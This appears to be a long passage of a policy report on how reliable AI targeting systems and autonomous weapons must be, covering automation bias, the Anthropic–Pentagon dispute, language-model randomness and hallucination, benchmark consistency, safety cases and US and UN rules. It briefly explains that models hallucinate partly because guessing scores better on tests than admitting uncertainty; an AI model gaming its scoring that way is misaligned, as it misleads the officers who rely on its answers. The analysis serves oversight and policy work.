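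*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of the consequences. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

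Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. The cars behaved roughly as designed, but one power cut made many of them need help from the same few people at once. Stanford CIS adds that some cars blocked others, which is hard to fix if remote workers handle each car separately.

The same thing could happen to a fleet of drones. Suppose ten operators each need two minutes to check a proposed attack, so together they can check 300 an hour. On an ordinary day, 100 drones each send two requests an hour, and the operators keep up. If smoke over a battlefield raises this to six requests an hour per drone, 300 requests are waiting after the first hour, and a new request waits an hour to be checked. The operators can either let targets escape or cut each check to one minute.

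Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden increases in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that they ask remote operators for help less often. At a hearing in March 2026, the company would not disclose how many cars it has per remote operator, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. Asking less often is sensible for a taxi at a dark traffic signal, but a drone that did so when its operators were busy would lose its human check during confusion, when that check matters most.

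### How often people approve a wrong recommendation

A person who approves each attack is another channel, whose failure rate is the share of wrong recommendations they approve. If the network raises a false alarm on 1 civilian vehicle in 10,000 and the operator approves a fifth of those, the system wrongly attacks 1 civilian vehicle in 50,000. To reach 1 in 100,000, the operator has to reject nine out of ten wrong recommendations.

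Experiments suggest that people have difficulty catching a computer's errors. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task and a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid recommended a wrong action, the students followed it about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. They also missed 41% of the problems that the aid failed to report, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same problems.

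Experts are better at catching wrong outputs, but they still miss too many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced chose the right grade for 82% of images when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced did so for 80% and 20%.

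The average effect across studies is smaller. A 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found that wrong advice from medical decision aids raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. It listed workload and time pressure among the factors that affect over-reliance on such aids. None of these experiments involved officers approving attacks, so an army would have to measure the effect on its own operators.

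A more accurate network can make the human check worse, because people are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did.

Those proportions happen to match the drone's. With ten lawful targets among 10,000 objects, about half of the network's recommendations are wrong at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, and about one in 100 at a rate of 1 in 100,000. If operators missed errors as often as Wolfe's volunteers missed tools, the combined false-alarm rates of network and operator would be about 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 330,000. Cutting the network's rate by a factor of 100 would therefore cut the combined rate by a factor of only about 23.

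As a partial remedy, airport security inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. An army could likewise mix known wrong recommendations into operators' work to keep them alert and measure how many errors they catch. If an operator rejects 30 planted errors in a row, the army can be 95% confident that the operator approves at most about 10% of errors like those. The release code would have to block every planted recommendation, or the test could cause an attack.

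### When a human check only moves the blame

In 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli outlet, on Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told him they often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the program was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military said the system was only a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

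If the officers' account is right, the check could catch a woman whom the program had marked by mistake but not a male civilian, because the officers were not checking whether the man was a militant. More time would have helped only if they had also had other evidence. The Patriot crew that approved the attack on a British jet in 2003 similarly relied on the system's own classification.

A human check lowers the failure rate when the person has information that the network did not use, enough time to examine it, and the freedom to refuse without being punished for a lost target. A drone's operator, for example, might watch live video of people boarding a bus when the network had classified only a single frame. Even then, the army knows how much the check helps only if it counts the wrong recommendations that operators stop.

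Without those conditions, approval mostly changes who is blamed for the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because the person nearest the failure absorbs the blame despite having had little control over it, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Blaming that person also removes pressure to repair the network, because an inquiry can end once it has blamed the operator who pressed the button.

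### Reasons for human control besides error rates

Some arguments for human control would apply even to a network that never misclassified anything. Scharre describes in *Army of None* how a girl of about five or six walked around his sniper team's position in Afghanistan with her goats. The soldiers later realised that she had been reporting on them to Taliban fighters by radio. Scharre believes that the law of war would have allowed them to shoot her, but none of them considered it. A weapon could have correctly classified her as a lawful target and shot her, which almost everyone would call wrong.

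Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that a human must decide to use lethal force and take moral responsibility for each life lost. On this view, letting a machine kill someone whom no human has considered treats that person as an object, whatever the machine's error rate. Requiring human decisions also slows a war down. A commander who has to find people willing to approve 1,000 attacks a day has a reason to ask whether all are necessary.

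Critics reply that bombing a set of coordinates shows the victims no more respect, and that soldiers' judgement includes revenge and panic as well as mercy. If a machine killed fewer civilians, requiring a person's approval would sacrifice lives for a principle. That objection is serious for a ship under missile attack, where few would insist that a person judge each incoming missile. It is weaker for a drone over a road, because the drone can usually wait for someone to check the target.

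Having an operator approve each shot is also not enough to satisfy the moral case for human control. An operator who accepts every recommendation within 20 seconds has not considered the victim. A commander who studies one village for a day, decides that its four rocket launchers are worth attacking, and confines the drone to those four for an hour may have exercised more judgement, even though nobody approves the individual shots.

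## Whether general-purpose AI models are reliable enough for weapons

The drone's network does only one task, whereas a general-purpose model such as Anthropic's Claude could read a commander's order, study pictures of the village and direct the drones itself. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude in weapons that attack without human approval, saying such models were not reliable enough.

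### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The terms of use that applied to the Pentagon always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

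Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), writing that the most advanced models were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He also argued that without proper oversight such weapons could not exercise the judgement of trained troops. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Amodei gave neither a measured nor a required failure rate, so outsiders cannot tell how far short he thought the models fell.

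The Pentagon stated its position in its January 2026 strategy, which also set the 30-day deadline for adopting new models. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (Department of War (2026)). He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. The public text contains no estimate of either risk and no acceptable failure rate.

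At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He objected to a company deciding what the military may do, which is a separate question from how often Claude fails. Permitting "any lawful use" does not settle how reliable Claude must be, because the law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks but sets no numerical limit on failure rates.

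Anthropic's veto was also limited, because its restrictions were only contract terms. The company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and it could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

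Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. The government had conceded in her court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the defence secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

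At a hearing in May, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Anthropic had raised much the same concern to keep Claude out of one kind of weapon, but that concern was now a reason to keep Claude out of the Pentagon altogether.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Judges have not been asked in either lawsuit to decide whether a language model is reliable enough for a weapon.

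### Random answers and false statements

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a drone sends a picture of a school bus to a model, and the model assigns the answer "military" a probability of 2%. If the drone sends the same picture 50 times, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the answers is "military".

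Developers can remove most of this randomness by always taking the model's most likely answer. That corrects the school bus error, but if the model gives "military" a probability of 60% for a particular ambulance, every drone in the fleet will now misclassify that ambulance every time.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, an officer might ask whether anyone has seen civilians near a target, and the model might answer "no" when the surveillance report is missing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucinations partly to how tests are scored. Most tests give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty.

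A weapon's developers could score answers differently. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses 99, guessing raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 99% likely to be right. This helps only if the model can estimate that likelihood. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the November 2026 test of easy questions, the 18 models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of the cases that Kelly and colleagues counted as wrong answers. A drone that held its fire whenever the model was unsure would have fired in nearly all the other cases.

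### Cummings's proposed ban

Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former Navy fighter pilot, would go further than Anthropic. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), she calls on governments and other organisations to ban generative AI, which includes language models, from controlling, directing, guiding or governing any weapon. The ban would last until people can model and predict hallucinations.

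If an army can predict when an AI model will fail, it can avoid using the model in those conditions. For example, it can ground its drones in smoke if developers know that the drones' neural network fails there. But an army has no particular condition to avoid if a model can give a false answer to any order or image without warning.

One reply is that no other part of a weapon has to meet this standard. Aviation regulators accept tyres, even though nobody can predict which one will burst, because bursts are rare enough and aircraft can survive them. But unlike a tyre's, a language model's failure rate can change greatly with the wording of its instructions, as Angell and colleagues found.

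A better reply is that the ban applies to a type of software, whatever the software does. It would allow the drone's classifier, which is not generative but whose mistakes are also hard to predict. It would forbid a language model from steering a drone even if the drone's release code blocked every shot outside a marked area. A limit on wrongful engagements would cover both drones. In the ban's favour, checking whether a weapon contains a language model is much easier than proving a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Militaries would also lose little from the ban at present if Horowitz and Kahn are right that weapons need narrow software.

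The ban's wording may not cover the most important way militaries now use these models. Maven recommends targets to people, and it is unclear whether a recommendation "directs" a weapon.

A demonstrated failure rate for the particular job would be a better condition than predictability. An army could safely use a model whose false answers were unpredictable if they came only once in ten million decisions, even with an enemy trying to cause them. Nobody has published such a rate for a general-purpose model that selects targets, so for now this condition would keep these models out of that job, as Cummings's ban would.

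### One success, every success and other wordings

A model that is right 98% of the time, with independent errors, gets ten answers in a row right about 82% of the time (0.98^10) and a hundred in a row about 13% of the time. Researchers use two measures for repeated tries. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. Pass@*k* suits a mathematician who can check ten attempted proofs, keep one that works and discard the rest. Pass^*k* is the relevant measure for a weapon because an army cannot take back a shot.

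If a model answers a question correctly in five of six attempts, any four of those attempts include a right answer, so pass@4 is 100%. But the chance that four attempts drawn at random from the six are all right is only one in three.

*τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) tests customer-service agents, models that use other software to carry out tasks in several steps. It introduced pass^*k*, the probability that an agent completes a task on all of *k* tries. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks on one try and fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks on all eight tries.

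A model may answer a question correctly each time it is repeated but fail when the question is put in another form. Kelly and colleagues tested the effects of both repetition and new versions with their groups of four questions, whose versions differ in details such as names, clause order or picture layout. The table separates the two effects, which together lowered the five best models' scores from 96–98% on single tries to an average of 86%. Its column for independent errors shows the single-try rate raised to the fourth power.

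| Model | Right on one try | Right on four tries at the same question | Four tries if errors were independent | Right on four tries at all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 76.1% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 31.3% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, got nearly the same questions wrong on every try. Its score fell only 0.3 percentage points when it had to answer a question correctly four times in a row, but another 5 points when it also had to answer the other three versions correctly. Taking a vote over several tries would barely help, because it got about 2.1% of questions wrong on all four tries, compared with 2.2% on a single try. Testing such a model on the same question a thousand times would reveal little more than testing it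 once.

It was hard to predict which version of a question a model would fail. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failure had failures on exactly one version, and a mistake on one version only weakly predicted mistakes on the others. But different models often failed on the same version. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on one version, which had 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three versions had 11 wrong answers in total. Buying models from several companies would not have protected a user from that question.

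Some of the common mistakes would matter in a drone. Misjudged positions, directions or paths in a picture caused 31% of the wrong answers, and miscounted objects caused 23%. Partly hidden or overlapping objects contributed to 16%. In another 8%, the model answered the familiar form of a question and overlooked a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. If an officer added "except those heading north" to a standard order, a model that overlooks changed details could follow the standard order and miss the exception.

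Longer reasoning helped mainly on non-visual questions. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length, its score for complete consistency rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. People showed the opposite pattern, doing best on visual questions and worst on mathematical ones. An officer checking a model's work may therefore trust it most on the tasks the officer finds easiest, which are often the ones where the model is weakest.

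The same problem arises when AI agents carry out longer tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' consistency between runs and their resistance to small changes had improved more slowly than their accuracy.

### Time horizons at high success rates

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. METR put this time horizon at up to 27 hours for public models on its newest tasks, most of which involve software (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). In March 2025 the longest was about an hour.

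A weapon that fails half the time is useless for most purposes, so the horizon at higher success rates matters more. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate it in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its chance of success halves every 27 hours, like the amount of a radioactive substance. For a success rate *p*, the longest task is:

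27 hours × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

| Success rate | Longest task at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.99% | 14 seconds |
| 99.999% | 1.4 seconds |

Ord found that the formula fitted METR's early data well, but did not know whether it would hold for other tasks. It may be too generous. In METR's original study (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), the horizon at 80% success was roughly a fifth of the horizon at 50%, whereas a constant failure rate would make it about a third. If the S-shaped curve that METR fits to its results is as steep today as it was then, the 27-hour horizon at 50% success shrinks to about 8 minutes at 99% and 2 seconds at 99.99%.

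The formula can also underestimate a model's reliability. An agent that writes software can run its code and fix the mistakes it finds, so an error in the first hour doesn't have to ruin the remaining 26. Some tasks may also be much easier for a model than others of the same length. If a model always succeeds at half of the 27-hour tasks and never at the other half, its 50% horizon is 27 hours, but a user who gives it only tasks from the first half will see no failures.

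A model can also fail at short tasks more often than its time horizon implies. If it fails at one short task in 100 because it cannot count overlapping objects, shortening the tasks further will not raise its success rate to 99.99%. *Humanity's First Exam*, whose visual questions typically took people about a minute, suggests that such failures exist. A model with a 27-hour horizon and a constant failure rate should fail at a one-minute task about once in 2,300 tries, but GPT-6.2 Astra failed about once in 45, some 50 times as often. The comparison is harsh, because the researchers chose questions that some model had already got wrong, and few of the questions resemble METR's software tasks. It still shows that applying a failure rate from programming to recognising things in pictures would be misleading.

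METR's method cannot show whether a model achieves very high success rates. To show a 99.99% success rate on tasks of a given length, the model would have to complete about 30,000 of them without a failure, by the 3/*n* rule, and the answer key would have to be almost perfect.

### The pace of improvement

Reliability is improving quickly in absolute terms. Two model updates each roughly halved the chance of at least one mistake in a group's sixteen answers, from 17% to 8% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 50% to 26% between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

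GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate on single tries is 2.2%, which would have to halve about eleven times to reach 1 in 100,000. METR reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If errors on easy questions halved at that pace, eleven halvings would take a little over three years.

Nobody has good grounds for extending the trend that far. The remaining errors are mostly visual, and extra reasoning has reduced those the least. But AI has beaten many pessimistic forecasts, and developers who trained a model on drone images might progress faster than general tests suggest. Somebody therefore needs to repeat the measurement if a ban or contract term refers to what models can do "today", as Amodei's statement does.

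### What these tests cannot show about targeting

Even a perfect score on *Humanity's First Exam* would show little about whether a model is reliable enough for a weapon. The exam has only 544 questions, so a model that answered all of them correctly could still have an error rate of 1 in 180.

The questions also differ from targeting, so a model could seem better or worse on them than it would be in use. An image generator made many of the pictures, and no enemy was trying to deceive the model. A miss counts the same as a false alarm. The researchers also counted a refusal to answer as a failure, which is right for a harmless question about coffee mugs, but a drone that refuses to classify an unclear vehicle may be working as its designers intended.

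Cummings draws on driverless cars in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* to warn that testing AI for weapons only in simulation could lead to catastrophic oversights. She wants governments to build physical test ranges and agree on common test methods.

The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version of Claude before approving it. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, they give it requests that mimic real uses and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. The installed model cannot change by itself, so the results stay valid for that version as long as the conditions stay the same. A new version replaces the whole model, so the testing starts again.

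This is a serious obstacle under the 30-day deadline, because a hundred drones would need about 30 days to fly the 3,000 test sorties. Stored recordings speed up retesting of a classifier, but they are much less useful for a general-purpose model that also decides where the drone flies and when it looks again, because the new model would have taken different pictures.

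## Deciding whether to field the system and when to withdraw approval

The drone's developers now have flight records, red-team reports, audits of the training data and proofs about the release code. Somebody still has to decide whether this evidence justifies letting the drone attack without a person's approval. In Britain, the operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and military aircraft have to support similar decisions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

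### A safety case for the vehicle classifier

A safety case starts with a claim precise enough that evidence could show it to be false. For the drone, the claim might be that at most 1 in 100 of its attacks will be wrongful over the next 90 days, in one district, in daylight and clear air. The developers split this into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence. They then give an argument for why the smaller claims together establish the main one.

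| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 is low enough | Counts showing ten lawful targets among 10,000 objects, and a lawyer's check of the target list | Enemy vehicles leave the district, or the list includes army ambulances |
| The network met that rate in the test | 3,000 sorties without a false alarm | Errors cluster more than the developers assumed, or wrong labels hid false alarms |
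| Traffic in the test resembles traffic in the district | Recordings from both | Fighting fills the roads with burnt-out trucks and crowded buses |
| The drone runs the software that passed the test | Matching scores on the drone's own chip | Somebody installs an update |
| An enemy cannot easily cause false alarms | A red team with a copy of the network failed for four weeks | The enemy tries a pattern that the team did not |

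The weakest part of the case for fielding the system is the claim that the test traffic resembles the real traffic. The developers must collect their evidence before the fighting, and the fighting changes the traffic. More test flights over the same roads can't fix this, because the calculation based on those flights assumes the resemblance.

Suppose an assessor gives this claim a 70% probability and each of the other four 95%. If the claims are independent, the probability that all five hold is 57%. Extra test flights that raised the second claim to 99% would increase the combined probability to only 59%. Filming the district after a skirmish might raise the weakest claim to 85%, which would increase the combined probability to 69%. The assessor can use these figures to decide where more evidence would help most, but they are not the probability that the drone is safe, because it could meet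 its limit even if one of the claims is false.

### Defeaters and confirmation bias

A defeater is a reason to doubt a safety case. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein distinguish defeaters by what they attack. A false alarm during an exercise counts against the claim itself. If the labellers confused two kinds of truck, the evidence is in doubt. If all 3,000 sorties took place over peaceful roads, the evidence may be sound, but no conclusion about wartime roads follows from it.

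People who write safety cases may not look hard for defeaters. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that asking engineers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias. She would rather they try to show that it is unsafe.

In 2006 a British military patrol plane, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had missed the key dangers. They had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, and they had treated the safety case as paperwork.

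Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and rename them "risk cases". An army can also have people who gain nothing from approval search for defeaters, and require the final document to list every remaining doubt. There is little experimental evidence on how well such measures work, but they make a careless case easier to recognise, because a case for a new weapon that lists no doubts is hardly credible.

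### AMLAS and UL 4600

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a trained model. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021. It has six stages, each of which produces evidence and a piece of the argument:

1. Developers work out which hazards the model could contribute to, such as an attack on a bus.
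2. They turn these into requirements for the model, such as a maximum false-alarm rate and the weather in which it applies.
3. They collect data and justify it as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. They train the model and explain their choices.
5. They verify it on data that played no part in training.
6. They install it and show that the whole system can cope with its remaining errors.

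After a failure at one stage, the developers return to an earlier one. AMLAS does not supply a failure rate, which has to come from the safety analysis of the whole weapon. The method is meant for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and then stay fixed. That describes the drone's classifier, but AMLAS is poorly suited to a general-purpose model that plans flights and interprets orders.

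UL 4600 is a standard for products such as driverless cars that operate without human supervision. The American safety organisation UL first published it in 2020, and Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety researcher, led the drafting. The standard lists the subjects a safety case has to address, along with common mistakes, and requires an independent assessment. Developers choose the level of risk they consider acceptable and must defend that choice. An assessor can find that a case has gaps or contradicts itself, but the standard does not specify whether one wrongful attack in 100 is tolerable.

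### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States does not require a safety case in this form. Its main rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive was still in force in mid-2026, when a Senate committee proposed writing its review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

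Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon covered by the directive must pass realistic tests, however the Pentagon buys it. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it will stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or request an operator's input. Developers must also show that they can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways.

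Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development starts, and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects, not people. A ship's automatic defence against missiles would probably not need senior review, while the drone over the road would need both approvals.

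The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and a legal review.

The directive specifies no failure rate or level of confidence. Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and developers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". The under secretary for research is supposed to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". The directive reasonably explains that minimising failures does not mean never firing, but it does not define the acceptable level.

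The directive's definition of an unintended engagement depends on whom or what commanders and operators meant to attack, so a wrongful engagement may not count as unintended. If an old database entry leads a commander to order an attack on a school they believe is a barracks, the weapon arguably hits its intended target. A programme could therefore report very few unintended engagements even if it had caused many wrongful ones.

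The 2012 version said that testing should "ensure" that weapons worked as intended. Scharre (2023) called the new wording, "provide sufficient confidence", a softer requirement. The new wording is also more accurate, since no finite test can ensure anything about a learned system. But it sets no threshold that a tester can check, such as "95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000", so the officials who want the weapon can decide afterwards how much confidence was enough.

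Outsiders know little about how the reviews work. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service, which found no weapon known to have gone through the senior review that the 2012 directive created. In January 2023 a Pentagon official refused to say whether any had. It may be that no weapon needed the review, or that the results are secret. In either case, outsiders cannot judge how strict the reviewers are.

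### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires member states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the treaty. The United States signed but never ratified it, and reviews its weapons under its own directives. Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding.

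The state that wants the weapon carries out the review itself and need not publish the result. The treaty also forbids attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military target, but neither rule specifies how many errors make a weapon indiscriminate.

A false-alarm rate that is tolerable for a classifier where targets are common makes most attacks wrongful where targets are rare. A lawyer who approves the drone without restricting where it flies has approved its use in both settings. The review therefore has to cover the operating conditions as well as the machine. Lawyers need the measured error rates to do this, so a review done before the test results are in can only be provisional.

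### The 2026 proposals in Congress

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill with a section on autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft endorsed such weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but it also partly defined the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The draft would also ban using AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

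The draft's most useful provision for reliability is a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If two branches of the military use the same network, one could learn from the other's false alarms. The draft's test standard is weaker because it repeats the directive's requirement that weapons be "sufficiently robust to minimize failures" without specifying a failure rate.

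Much of the text came from a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and parts from one by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's aim as keeping humans in authority over lethal force. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) welcomes the Senate's steps but finds important gaps in the protection of civilians. In the autumn, the Center for American Progress called for strong limits in the final bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

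Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House Armed Services Committee released that final version on December 8. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has sections on deputy directors for the Pentagon's operational test office, a test and evaluation repository with regional test hubs, and an alternative test pathway for selected programmes. The committee draft's rules on autonomous weapons bind the Pentagon only if they are in the text that becomes law.

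### The UN talks in Geneva

International rules are further off. On November 21, 2026, a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of experts will instead draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will then decide whether to make it binding.

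The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons. Most participating governments disagreed, because states had not written that law with automated targeting in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed on the final night. At about 2 a.m. it read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 delegates had replaced the first with "elaborate" and deleted the second. Løvold thinks states that want binding rules now have to pursue them elsewhere. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the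 result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate.

A treaty outside the convention could be stricter, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined. Either kind of agreement could require a measured error rate, but so far the dispute has been about whether to have binding rules at all.

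### Where the rules contain a number

| Rule | What it requires | Permitted failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| FAA guidance for airliners | Catastrophic failure conditions must be extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| IEC 61508, lowest to highest level | Safety equipment must work when something goes wrong | 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 per demand |
| AMLAS and UL 4600 | A justified safety argument | The developer proposes and defends one |
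| Directive 3000.09 | "Sufficient confidence" and "appropriate" human judgement | None |
| Article 36 | A decision on whether use would be lawful | None |
| Senate committee's draft | "Sufficiently robust" weapons | None |
| Geneva mandate of 2026 | A draft instrument | None |

The rules should require each approval to state its own permitted false-alarm rate, the confidence with which testers have demonstrated it and the conditions in which it applies. A single limit for all autonomous weapons would be a mistake, because the rate the drone needs varies a thousandfold with how common targets are, and a looser limit can be justified for a ship under missile attack than for a drone over a road. The military could keep the figures in each approval from the enemy and still show them to Congress's auditors.

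### The people who check

Rules with words like "sufficient" depend heavily on whoever applies them, and the Pentagon has been cutting the staff who do. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff cuts at the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether the armed forces test their weapons under realistic conditions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Remaining staff had to take on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know. They told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings.

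The office's staff also worried that the armed forces could avoid some tests by using the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route that is growing. Under the directive, the office judges only the autonomous weapons under its oversight, so a fast-track drone that is not on the list would miss that independent check, although the armed forces run their own tests and might still test it. The Senate draft would give the office more work on autonomous weapons in a year when the Pentagon proposed to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

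A second GAO audit, published in October 2026, looked at the Pentagon's responsible-AI programme. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in a 2022 plan were still incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

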